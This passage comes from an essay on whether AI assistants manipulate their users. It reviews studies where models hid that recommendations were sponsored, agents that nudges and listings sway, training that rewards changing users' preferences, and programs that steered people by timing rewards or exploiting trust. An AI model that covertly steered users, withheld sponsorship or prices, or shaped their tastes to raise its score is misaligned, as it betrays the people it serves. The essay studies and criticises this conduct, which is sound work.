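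A second experiment comes closer to steering someone without saying anything false. The customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues, who used another language model to grade the answers, found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, 65 percent of the time on average they didn't say it was sponsored, and 21 percent of the time they left out its price.

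The models were working for a booking site, so they were in the position of the saleswoman with the suits, not of a personal shopper. That is a fair defense of the models in the experiment, but it is less comforting about assistants, because the customer sees the same friendly text whether the assistant works for the customer or the seller. "Most people assume that AI agents also work for them," says Hubbard, who wrote the report announced in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*

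Telling a model whom to serve helps only sometimes. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act solely in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often but still recommended it in some cases. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended thinking turned off, recommended it much less often whether the instruction favoured the customer or the company. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma studied assigned roles directly in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026). According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), they varied the party for whom an AI shopping agent acts. They call the effect "role-induced sponsorship bias". If an agent's treatment of sponsors depends on the role a company writes for it, users have good reason to want to know that role.

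A model may also favour its maker when nobody has suggested it. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports a test of coding agents that were free to choose which company's AI their program would call. Claude chose the development kit of its maker, Anthropic, more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers told each agent that the rival's kit was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude mostly didn't. The reason may be innocent, such as each model knowing its own maker's tools best. But if a human adviser always recommended her employer's products, her clients would want to know, even if her reason was that she knew those products best.

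None of this shows that companies are running their consumer assistants in this way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the platforms' documentation and found a cautious pattern of clearly labelled ads. The newest models that Wu and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and the rates differ too much between models to predict those of later ones. However, Maier and colleagues also found sponsored recommendations when they repeated the flight test on a mostly different set of models, so the behaviour isn't limited to the 23 that Wu and colleagues tested. It also isn't limited to simulated customers, since chatbots got real people to choose sponsored books in the experiments Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) report in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. A provider would have to do little to produce this behaviour,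 since a sentence in a system prompt was enough in the flight experiments.

### Steering the user through her assistant

Even an assistant whose provider is perfectly loyal may pass on someone else's influence. Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading language models a decision task designed for people, adding defaults, suggestions, highlighted information, or nudges that a model of human choice predicted would work best. Cues that shift people's choices slightly shifted the language models' choices far more, sometimes towards better outcomes and sometimes towards worse ones. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Some newer reasoning models were only about as sensitive as people, but inconsistently, and they used considerable computing to get there.

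This changes what the modest results of nudging experiments mean for Ana. Highlighting a hotel might hardly affect her choice if she read the page herself. But if her assistant reads the page and brings her one hotel, the highlighting may determine where she stays, and she will never see it. In PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, Cherep says many applications of AI agents tacitly assume that the agents will react to uncertainty roughly as people do, or more rationally.

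Shopping experiments also support this. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested 17 agents more than 80,000 times on a realistic shopping site, varying prices, ratings and nudges. All three, along with the order of the options, strongly affected what the agents chose, and people were much less sensitive to them. Reassuringly, the agents treated a user's stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as hard rules. That would protect Ana on price, but not on anything she hadn't thought to mention, such as which week she would rather not travel.

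Placement may matter less than these results suggest. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, conclude that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its position once people delegate the search, and that an agent's susceptibility to position bias depends on its configuration. But sellers control what their products display, and Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that simple changes to a product's description could win its seller significant market share among AI buyers. Frey and Ethayarajh, in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use *mecha-nudging* to mean subtle changes of presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They looked for signs of it in more than six million product listings on Etsy and found that listings from after ChatGPT's release contain more information that models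 can use in choosing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, found in tests with simulated users that an outside company could make an assistant that offers unrequested suggestions serve the company's own ends.

A duty of loyalty doesn't cover all of this. If a hotel's web page sways Ana's assistant and her provider gains nothing, the provider hasn't been disloyal, though it may have been careless. Human agents owe their clients care and skill as well as loyalty. An assistant needs care and skill at least as much as loyalty if a highlighted box can sway it.

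### Loyal and still steering

Emile's tutor controls all of the boy's surroundings, but he is loyal, since everything he does is for the boy. Loyalty is therefore compatible with such control, and a duty to act in a person's "best interests" might even encourage it. An assistant that steered Ana to Lisbon for her own good, with no fee from a relocation firm, could claim to be just as loyal.

Fulay and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, describe a similar choice for models that represent people's views on policy. A *delegate* follows what people say they want, and a *trustee* does what it judges to be good for them in the long run. They found that trustee models can promote welfare on well-understood issues but risk paternalism, and lean towards their own default stance where there is no clear agreement. Whether a particular woman should live in Lisbon or Oslo is far from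 a well-understood issue.

Good results don't necessarily excuse such steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Irving was probably right to do this, all things considered, but it would have been better if he had found another way. That suggests something was wrong with the manipulation, even though it helped Tonya do what she had decided to do. Ana's well-meaning assistant has a weaker excuse than Irving, because Ana hasn't decided anything yet.

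A defender of loyalty can reply that the duty applies to the task and not to the user's whole life, which is how Genasci Smith and colleagues limit it. The task was to help Ana compare two cities, so an assistant that steered her towards one of them would have failed at it, however kindly it meant. This reply seems right for Ana. The limited duty gives less protection to someone who asks an assistant to help them live well, as Gabriel and colleagues expect some people to do, because almost any arrangement could then fall within the task.

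### Which right does the arranged month infringe?

Gibert has to name a right, and Parmer thinks she has no general theory from which to derive one. He illustrates this with one of her cases, in which Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it ad hoc to invoke this right while arguing that there is no right against being manipulated.

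The right not to be misled would cover the silent omission, if the list of flights implied that there were none to Oslo. It fits the arranged month less well, since both trips are on the calendar. A right to privacy might fit that case better, because the assistant used what it had learned from Ana's mail, which she had let it read so that it could help her. But she would also have reason to object to a cruder rule that put every user's Oslo trip on a night flight, and that rule would need no private information.

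A more promising candidate is her right over the things she lent. The assistant spends Ana's money, fills her calendar and invites her friends in her name. She gave it permission to do these things for her own purposes. Parmer himself points out that permissions normally have limits of this kind. In his example, someone who lets a guest into his house hasn't agreed to let the guest break the furniture. A hotel's parking attendant who uses a guest's car to deliver parcels for a friend has wronged the guest, even if he brings it back undamaged and with a full tank. On this account, the provider has wronged Ana in much the same way, by using what she lent for purposes other than hers. This is an ordinary right against interference with what is hers, so Gibert could accept it without adding a special right against manipulation.

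What the right forbids depends on what Ana permitted, and the provider will have written the terms. If the terms include "partners may influence suggestions" and she clicked to accept them, the provider can claim that she agreed. She could answer that no reader would take that to mean a night flight to Oslo in the week the accounts close. If the provider had told her that it did mean this, and she had let the plan stand without objecting, it would be hard to say which of her rights the provider had infringed.

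## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Suppose the product manager at Ana's provider never wrote a rule about Lisbon and only asked the engineers to train the assistant to bring in more money. During training, the assistant tried many kinds of plans on many users. Plans that put the city without a fee in a bad week earned slightly more, so training made them more common. Ana is still offered the same night flight to Oslo and the same long weekend in Lisbon, even though nobody at the company ever considered her sleep.

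If a person had drawn up this calendar to collect the fee, many people would call it manipulation. They disagree about whether the word still applies when a training process produced the calendar. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give two reasons to expect AI systems to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Systems that learn from human writing can pick up manipulative tactics from it, and manipulation may also help a system score well on the objective its designers chose. For example, a video site's recommender trained to maximise viewing time could steer people into a ten-part series that they feel they have to finish because they have started it, whether or not they are getting much out of it.

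### The case for requiring an intention

Noggle and Renzo both build an intention into their definitions, so on their accounts the trained assistant has not manipulated Ana. There is good reason to require an intention, because without it almost anything that affects people other than through their judgment could count as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a summary by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors of their paper *Manipulative Machines*, gives the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has recently left a partner with whom he drank heavily. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but has obviously not manipulated him.

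Someone who thinks manipulation requires an intention can still object to Ana's arranged month, which could be a defective product. A driver whose brakes fail has a complaint against the manufacturer, even though the car didn't attack anyone. This position is sensible, but brakes fail in spite of what the manufacturer was trying to achieve, whereas the night flight is in Ana's calendar because flights like it made money. More training of the same kind would make the assistant better at choosing such flights.

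### Manipulating without a plan

People don't always know when they are manipulating someone. Imagine a man who turns gloomy whenever his wife arranges an evening out, so that she goes out less and less. He would be sincerely hurt if she accused him of manipulating her, because he has never planned anything and really does feel miserable when she leaves. The philosophers Marcia Baron and Kate Manne have suggested that people can manipulate without consciously meaning to. According to Carroll and colleagues, Baron holds that a manipulator has to intend some result and be reckless about how he gets it, but needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate.

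The case of the gloomy husband shows that manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can manipulate. The husband still wants his wife at home, and part of him may have noticed that sulking works. It is much less clear whether a trained assistant wants anything.

Klenk's theory in *Interpersonal Manipulation* covers such people by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence. Someone who tries to persuade Ana picks methods that help her see what reasons she has, while a manipulator picks whatever works. The manipulator may even use good arguments, as James did with his cousin in Gorin's example. Klenk's own example is a politician who wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment or whether the arguments help anyone understand the issue.

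On Klenk's account, an influence reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what she has reason to do *because* she recognises those reasons. A picture or a show of feeling can do this without any argument. A rested weekend in Oslo would reveal reasons to Ana by showing her what living there might be like.

This theory defines manipulation by something the influence lacks, so it need not require an intention to manipulate. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, extends it to software by asking what a method of influence is for. One of his examples is automated A/B testing, in which a program shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and then installs the most successful one. The winning page may contain a trick that its owner never thought of. If she wanted sales and paid no attention to how the page produced them, that can be enough, according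 to Klenk, to make her a manipulator. He adds that a recommender can itself function manipulatively if it shows people content because it holds their attention and not because it gives them reasons.

Klenk suggests testing whether a system is indifferent in this way by comparing what it did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An assistant with that aim would have given Ana two fair visits, so the arranged month fails the test. The open refusal also fails if training kept it because it sends people to Lisbon. Klenk doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, so he also counts sludge that customers can see, such as a subscription that is exhausting to cancel.

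The comparison may count too many cases as manipulation. Suppose the assistant reminds Ana of her deadline at breakfast instead of at midnight, because users reply more often then. Training selected the hour for its effect, and the hour reveals no reasons to her, yet Ana has nothing to complain about. Klenk acknowledges that his view risks classing all generative AI systems as manipulative, which would blur the line between their legitimate and illegitimate uses. He also holds that manipulation isn't always wrong, so he could call the reminder harmless manipulation. But then his definition would leave open which cases of manipulation matter.

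### Features that persist because they work

Some orchids look so much like female bees that male bees try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. Orchids have no intentions, but they evolved this resemblance because the ones that fooled more bees left more offspring.

Pepp and her co-authors imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, to users of every political leaning. Some viewers fantasise about an insurrection and others fear one, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this, so it would be false to say that the engineer was manipulating them.

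On this account, a feature of a system is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why the feature is there. The stranger at Daniel's dinner meets only the first condition. The stranger's face affected Daniel badly, but it would have been the same whatever its effect on him. The algorithm meets both conditions, since it shows the videos partly because they can keep people watching more than they would rationally have chosen to.

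The night flight to Oslo is in the calendar because such flights tended to produce fees, so it clearly meets the condition about explanation. It is less clear whether the flight bypasses Ana's reasoning, because she would allow for her tiredness if she thought carefully. But under this account, only what the feature *tends* to do matters. If most users mistake their own exhaustion for a fact about the city, the arrangement is manipulative even though Ana saw through part of it. Unlike in Barnhill's proposal, the verdict doesn't depend on how carefully Ana thought. The account doesn't help if nearly all users are careful and choose Lisbon because they saw more of it.

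Nyholm (2022), in *Technological Manipulation and Threats to Meaning in Life*, is more cautious. He starts from Baron's account of manipulation between people and concludes that technologies can relate to people in manipulation-*like* ways. On this view, people can object to how the month was arranged without accusing a program of scheming, which many are reluctant to do. In Ana's case, the view may differ from Pepp's mostly in wording, since her complaint about the calendar would be the same under either.

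One can also blame the people who built the assistant instead of the assistant itself. According to Cardiff University's summary, the companies behind such algorithms should take appropriate precautions before releasing them. A provider that trains an assistant on fees and never looks at the plans it produces is careless in the ordinary sense. The provider's excuse that it was surprised is also less convincing once researchers have published warnings about this kind of training.

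But negligence can't replace an account of manipulation, because people are always negligent about something specific, as a builder may be about a wall that falls on a passer-by. To accuse the provider of negligence, Ana has to describe what it carelessly allowed to happen to her, and then decide whether that was manipulation, disloyalty or just a bad plan. Training may also produce the arrangement even though the provider took every reasonable precaution. Nobody would then have been negligent, but the user would still have seen one city at its best and the other at its worst.

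### An incentive to change Ana

Carroll and colleagues propose a definition for cases like these. A system manipulates someone if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change" that person, and does so intentionally and covertly. They reach it by examining four features used in earlier definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the reward that the system receives in training. To find such incentives, researchers draw *causal influence diagrams*, which show what a system decides, what it gets its score for, and how the things in between affect one another. For Ana's assistant, the main chain looks like this:

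*the assistant's plan → what Ana meets → her preferences → her choice → the score*

The plan is a decision node, the score is a utility node, and the three items between them are parts of the world. The diagram also needs a second arrow directly from what Ana meets to her choice, because she can't accept something that never reaches her.

An *instrumental control incentive* exists for anything that lies on a path from the decision to the score. Ana's preferences lie on such a path, so the assistant has an incentive to influence them. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, stress that one can read this directly off the graph. The open refusal uses the short path, changing what Ana can book through the assistant but not necessarily what she likes. The arranged month uses the long path, by affecting how much she likes each city.

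A diagram can show that an assistant might gain from influencing someone, but numbers are needed to show whether it does. Suppose the assistant suggests a trip to Ana for one free weekend in each half of the month and scores a point whenever she accepts. Weekend A is a hike in the mountains, which suits her present taste, and she accepts it with probability 0.6 each time. Weekend B is by the sea in the south. She accepts B with probability 0.5 at first, but seeing the suggestion gives her a taste for such trips, and she accepts the next one with probability 0.9. The figures are invented to show how the incentive works.

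| Suggestions | First half | Second half | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| B, then B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

An assistant scored only on the first suggestion would show her the hike, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. An assistant scored on both does better by showing her the sea twice, which loses 0.1 points on the first suggestion but gains 0.3 on the second. With enough training, it will learn to do this.

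The seaside weekends still score higher if an acceptance in the second half counts for less than one in the first, as long as it counts for more than a third as much. If it is worth a fraction *w* of one in the first half, the hikes score 0.6 + 0.6*w* and the seaside weekends 0.5 + 0.9*w*. The seaside also scores higher if her taste changes only when she accepts the first seaside trip, not when the assistant merely suggests it, and the assistant goes back to the hike if she declines. The expected score is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.25, compared with 1.2 for the hikes.

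Scoring the assistant on one suggestion at a time would remove the incentive in this example, but only because the change in Ana comes too late to affect the first score. Ward and colleagues point out that the same incentive can exist within a single interaction. People usually read a post before deciding whether to "like" it, so a post that stirs up their emotions can change their mood in time to get the like.

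The assistant in the example doesn't need any concept of Ana's taste. A record showing that past users who saw the seaside first accepted more trips overall would be enough. Researchers have proposed training methods that stop a system from raising its score by changing a user's preferences, but ordinary training on the total score favours changing them whenever that raises the score.

### Acting as if

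An incentive alone doesn't make a system manipulative. A half-trained assistant may never have discovered that the seaside earns reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require intent, which they define without reference to consciousness. A system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They also mention four conditions that Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law: the system had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it.

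Ana's assistant easily meets three of the four conditions. It could have chosen another week, it can see which job she accepts, and the fee raises its score. Foresight is harder to establish. If the assistant writes out its reasoning before it acts, and notes there that tired visitors tend to choose the other city, then it fairly clearly foresees the effect. If it has only learned a pattern from past plans, people will disagree about whether it foresees anything.

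Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. This suggests a test that doesn't rely on foresight. One could retrain the assistant in a world where the relocation firm is in Oslo. The plan would depend on the fee if Lisbon then moved to the accounts week and Oslo got the long weekend, but not if Oslo stayed where it was because the fare was still lowest.

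The words "as if" let the definition cover systems that never had an incentive. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that does no reasoning and is only a lookup table, a fixed list of what to show in each situation. If it covertly influences every user in many different settings, it behaves exactly as a planner would, and they call it manipulative. If it influences one person in one setting and is otherwise random, they think it probably isn't manipulative. This fits the common view that influence by pure luck is not manipulation. It also means that one bad month for Ana proves little, and that the case against her assistant would have to rest on a pattern across many plans.

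The same two words cause the definition's main difficulty. Any behaviour is consistent with *some* goal, because one can always invent an objective that rewards only what the system did. A broken assistant that scattered trips at random would then be acting as if it had wanted exactly that scatter. Carroll and colleagues suggest counting only objectives that describe the behaviour more briefly than a plain list of it would. The goal "put the city without a fee in the user's worst week" could briefly describe ten thousand calendars, but no short goal would describe ten thousand random ones.

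In their sense, a system's influence is covert to the extent that a person is unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change her. The arranged month is covert because Ana doesn't know how its entries affect the fee, even though she can see them all. The silent omission is also covert, though they note that a recommender may be closer to coercion when it hides results from someone who relies on it.

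On Carroll and colleagues' account, the open refusal can't be manipulation because it isn't covert. They think that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and that someone who knows about it, refuses it and is influenced anyway has been coerced. If Ana complains about the refusal but still skips Oslo, twenty minutes of extra booking would count as coercion, which seems much too strong. Their division leaves out open but mild pressure, which includes most sludge and most nagging.

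With that exception, the definition handles arranged surroundings quite well. It requires an incentive to change a person, and Carroll and colleagues count changes in her behaviour as well as changes in her mind. If Ana reasons carefully from lopsided evidence, she has still done what the plan made more likely, so the definition can apply even when her reasoning has no fault.

Harm is the one feature Carroll and colleagues leave out. They treat it as neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, partly because people disagree about which changes are harmful and partly because measuring harm requires judging how the person would have turned out otherwise. Some researchers would count all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would then count as manipulative, because its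 whole purpose is to change what the student knows. But they think such caution is easier to justify when the stakes are high.

### Good and bad changes to a person's goals

The arithmetic about weekends also fits a more benign case. Someone drags a reluctant friend to the opera, and a year later the friend has a season ticket and may be grateful. The acceptance rates could be exactly the same as Ana's, so we can't tell from a score of 1.4 whether a taste was acquired or manipulated.

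There is an argument, prompted by the prospect of AI far more capable than a travel planner, that no principled line separates the two.

1. People don't have a fixed set of goals. They work out what they want as they go along, and what they meet on the way affects where they end up.
2. A wise friend and a manipulator can therefore both change what someone wants. Even a true and useful fact can do it.
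3. People who call one of these advice and the other manipulation are partly recording which change they like. They are also picturing each person's will as a source with no causes behind it, and asking whose will an action came from.
4. No such source exists. Ana's deepest wishes have causes too, including her upbringing, her friends and how well she slept.
5. So the distinction depends on a mistaken picture of people, and a system that understood people very well would have little use for it.

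If the argument is right, an instruction not to manipulate anyone might restrain a clumsy system but not a brilliant one. The obvious substitutes also have problems. A system that had to leave Ana's goals as they would have been without it might have to withhold facts she would be glad to know. A system that had no goals for what she ended up believing would be a bad teacher, since good teachers notice when a student is confused and try again. And if the system followed people's judgments about which influences are acceptable, it could slowly change those judgments.

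One reply is that a distinction can be useful without being sharp. Nobody can name the minute when afternoon becomes evening, but people still arrange to meet in the evening. Human judgment may be good enough for what consumer assistants do. This is reasonable for Ana's calendar, but it is less reassuring for a system that has years to shift people's judgment in small steps.

Another reply is to distinguish a person's basic values from her plans. Telling Ana that a shop is closed changes where she goes but not what she cares about, so a ban on changing her basic values would still allow an assistant to give her such information. This removes some of the difficulty, but the arranged month may not change her basic values either. She wanted interesting work and good company before the two trips and still wants them afterwards, but she has changed her mind about which city offers them.

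The most convincing reply, at least for Ana's choice of job, is that all her opinions have causes but they differ in what they respond to. A thermometer's reading always has causes too, but it mostly doesn't respond to the weather if the thermometer is fixed above a radiator. After a fair visit, Ana's opinion of Oslo would depend on what Oslo is like, whereas after a night flight in the accounts week she would have felt flat in almost any city. This difference doesn't require an uncaused will, and a system that could predict Ana perfectly could still detect it. It is also close to what Klenk means by revealing reasons.

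This reply works because Ana set out to learn about two real places, and her impressions of them can be more or less accurate. Her new taste for the seaside is a harder case because no fact about the sea or the mountains makes it correct for her to prefer one of them. She can still object that the assistant changed her taste to raise its score and never asked her. But she can't easily show that the new taste is worse than the old one, and her later satisfaction wouldn't settle that, just as it wouldn't for her choice of city.

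## Experiments on steering by controlling options and outcomes

Training may favour plans that change people, as in the example of Ana's seaside weekends, but this matters little if what people encounter hardly affects them. The trials of nudges found small average effects, but most nudges stay the same whatever a person does. An assistant can instead choose each arrangement based on how its user responded to the last one. A few experiments have given programs this kind of control, mostly over very simple choices.

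### Two squares and fifty rewards

In one of these experiments, a player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each pick, a smiley face means she has earned a cent, and a sad face means she has earned nothing. She never learns what the other square would have paid. Before each pick, a program decides whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay, and it can't change that decision after she picks. Its task is to get her to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. The rules require it to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it can't do this by assigning more rewards to the target.

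Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built the program from two neural networks. They trained the first to imitate players, using the records of 484 people who had played without anyone trying to steer them. It predicted each pick from the player's earlier picks and rewards. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that it kept a running summary of what had happened so far, so it could make different predictions for a player who had just won and one who had gone ten picks without a reward.

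They then trained the second network to steer the first, the imitation player. The second network set the rewards and scored a point each time the imitation player picked the target. Training the second network directly on people would have taken far too long because it needed an enormous number of practice games.

Finally, they tried it on 157 people recruited online. The first network now only followed each person's game and passed its running summary to the second network, which set the next rewards. People picked the target 70 percent of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. The imitation player had picked it 76 percent of the time, so real people were a little harder to steer.

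Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the program's tactics by watching it play against the imitation player. It placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and on the other square when she was unlikely to pick that one. In one game it opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while she was picking the target, which it now rewarded only occasionally, but often enough to keep her. If she strayed, it briefly placed more rewards on the target to bring her back. It also adapted to players who tended to alternate. Such a player usually returned to the target right after trying the other square and finding nothing, so the program put a reward on the other square for that pick.

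An assistant could do something similar with invitations. Suppose both of Ana's prospective employers hold several online open evenings during her month. The assistant could tell her about the Lisbon ones when she is free and about the Oslo ones when she is certain to be out. It would pass on every invitation, with the same number for each city. Those equal numbers would be little proof that it hadn't steered her. In the experiment, the program gave each square exactly 25 rewards and still steered people by controlling when the rewards came.

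The steering depended on having the right model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program to steer simulated players who followed *Q-learning*, a standard mathematical rule in which a player keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This program got the Q-learning players to pick the target 73 percent of the time, but got the network that imitated people to pick it only 58 percent of the time. The program trained to steer people got the Q-learning players to pick the target 55 percent of the time. A provider has records of how its own users respond, which it could use to build a good model, but a user's travel and friendships over a month are much harder to predict than a hundred clicks in an experiment.

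### Timing and trust

The second experiment tested control over timing. Players watched 350 shapes appear one after another. They had to press the space bar for common shapes, such as orange circles, and hold back for rare ones, such as blue triangles. One shape in ten was rare, and the program controlled only when the rare ones appeared. It received no information about the player, so it couldn't respond to her actions.

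The 139 people who played against this program made 11.7 errors on average, nearly a quarter more than the 9.5 made by people who saw the rare shapes at random times. Only the order of the shapes differed. The program placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when players were more likely to make errors. But it didn't put them all there, probably because people can stay alert through one short, difficult stretch.

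Of the three experiments, this one most resembles scheduling Ana's visit to Oslo for the week when her employer closes its accounts, because in both cases the person faces something difficult when she is least able to handle it. But the resemblance is limited, because pressing the wrong key is a slip that the player would correct if she could, while Ana will have weeks to think about what she saw in Oslo.

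In the third experiment, the program was the player's partner. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could send some of them to the program. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the program then decided how much to return. It could make money only if she trusted it enough to send some.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible for itself, and 209 people played against it. It repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people were sending more, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that returned random amounts.

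They trained another version to leave both sides with equal earnings, and tested it on 155 people. If a player sends 10 of her 20 units, the program receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both sides with 20. But if she sends only 4, she keeps 16 and the program receives 12, so she is ahead whatever it does. The fair version therefore also had to win people's trust with generous early repayments, so that they would send enough for an equal split. It left a smaller gap in earnings than the random partner or the selfish version.

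So the same method can serve a fair aim or a selfish one, and generous treatment at the start is weak evidence of which. If Ana's assistant has booked her excellent restaurants for a year, she has good reason to trust it with restaurants, but much less reason to trust it with a choice that earns its provider a fee, since the selfish program also behaved well until it had more to gain by stopping.

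### A competition to steer strangers

Dezfouli and colleagues took the game with two squares from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which announced a contest to find the best way to steer the game's players. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two approaches. A choice architect relies on general principles from psychology, for instance that first impressions last. A *choice engineer* uses a mathematical model that predicts how much each reward will change the next choice. They give the example of someone who runs a weekly seminar and knows which guest lecturers are the most interesting. An architect might put the best lecturers first to get students into the habit of coming, while an engineer would try to calculate how to spread them over the year to maximize total attendance.

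There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each square over a hundred picks. That is far too many to try on people, but a computer can search for a good one using a model of the player. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this with a simulated player that followed the Q-learning rule. An architect's schedule, which put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other square's at the end, got the player to pick the target 55 percent of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64 percent, and a program that adapted to the player's picks reached 70 percent. When they optimised for the wrong model, the results fell to 53 and 52 percent, worse than the architect's simple rule.

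For the contest, the organisers recruited 3,521 people online and had each of them make a hundred choices against one of the entries. Some entries were fixed schedules and others were programs that adapted. The most effective entry, an adaptive program by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues called RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), got people to pick the target 69.8 percent of the time.

Its designers got the idea from testing fixed schedules on friends and members of their laboratory, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of them. The people tested kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people like being able to predict what will happen, and might stay with a predictable square even if it gives no more rewards. They didn't use a mathematical model of choice.

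RaCaS therefore rewarded picks of the target in a pattern that a player could follow. At first every second pick earned a reward, then every third, then every fourth, and then every fifth. In the last forty picks the gaps grew shorter again. If the player tried the other square, the pattern stopped and resumed only after she had gone back to the target for a while. After ten unrewarded picks of the target in a row, the program made the pattern easier. It placed rewards on the other square mainly when the target was also about to give one, because the player was then unlikely to switch. It left the other square's remaining rewards until the end.

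The average of 69.8 percent is 1.16 standard deviations above an even split, which is a very large effect compared with the averages for nudges. But RaCaS had an easier task. A nudge usually competes with habits, tastes and other information, whereas RaCaS controlled everything players could find out about two squares they had no reason to care about, and it had a hundred picks over which to influence them. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that the effect might be weaker outside the laboratory, though they note that they chose many of the program's settings arbitrarily and could probably improve it.

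The organisers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about psychological hunches. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach in their task. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule came from a model called CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules that relied on intuition or Q-learning. CATIE combines several tendencies in how people choose, such as following trends and repeating their last choice.

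The two results are probably compatible, because the organisers seem to be comparing fixed schedules while RaCaS adapted to each player. The best fixed schedule entered by the designers of RaCaS reached about 64 percent, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that it did not differ significantly from the winner among the fixed entries. So adapting to the player added several percentage points over a good fixed schedule. Where the idea came from seems to have mattered less, since a hunch about predictability and a pair of neural networks both reached about 70 percent. A provider might therefore be able to steer its users without a sophisticated theory of them, as long as it can react to what they do.

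### True rewards and a false impression

Nobody told the players anything false about the squares. A smiley face meant the player had earned a cent, and a sad face meant she had not. But each player saw a biased sample of the squares' outcomes, because the program put many of the other square's rewards where she wouldn't look.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a vicious circle. The less often a player picks the other square, the easier it is for the program to hide that square's rewards from her. When she does try it, she often finds nothing, which gives her another reason to avoid it. The researchers call the result "a false estimate of reality established by incomplete evidence".

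Based on their averages, a typical player picked the target about 70 times and found about 19 rewards there, and picked the other square about 30 times and found six or seven. That works out to a reward on roughly 27 percent of her target picks and 21 percent of her other picks, while the true figure was 25 percent for both squares. The gap she saw was fairly small, but it favored the target for most of the game and so gave her no reason to change her habits.

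A mistake of this kind tends to last because the person who makes it stops collecting evidence. Someone who has a bad meal at a new restaurant may never go back, and so never finds out that the regular cook was away that night. If she has a bad meal at her favourite restaurant, she returns the following week and the bad meal soon stops mattering. To put someone off Oslo, an assistant would therefore need to spoil only her first visit.

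The experiments bear on the dispute over whether arranging someone's surroundings can be manipulation. Raz and Mills distinguish changing a person's options from changing how she sees them. In the game, the program changed only when the squares gave rewards, which looks like a change to the player's circumstances. But if those rewards led her to believe that one square was worse, the program also changed how she saw her options. People learn about the world largely through experience, so someone who controls their experiences can often control their beliefs.

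This makes the two views closer than they first appear. A philosopher who thinks manipulation must act on the mind can still condemn the program's designers for intentionally giving players a false belief. The arranged month gives Ana a similar sample. Oslo has good evenings, just as the neglected square had its 25 rewards, but Ana sleeps through them in her hotel.

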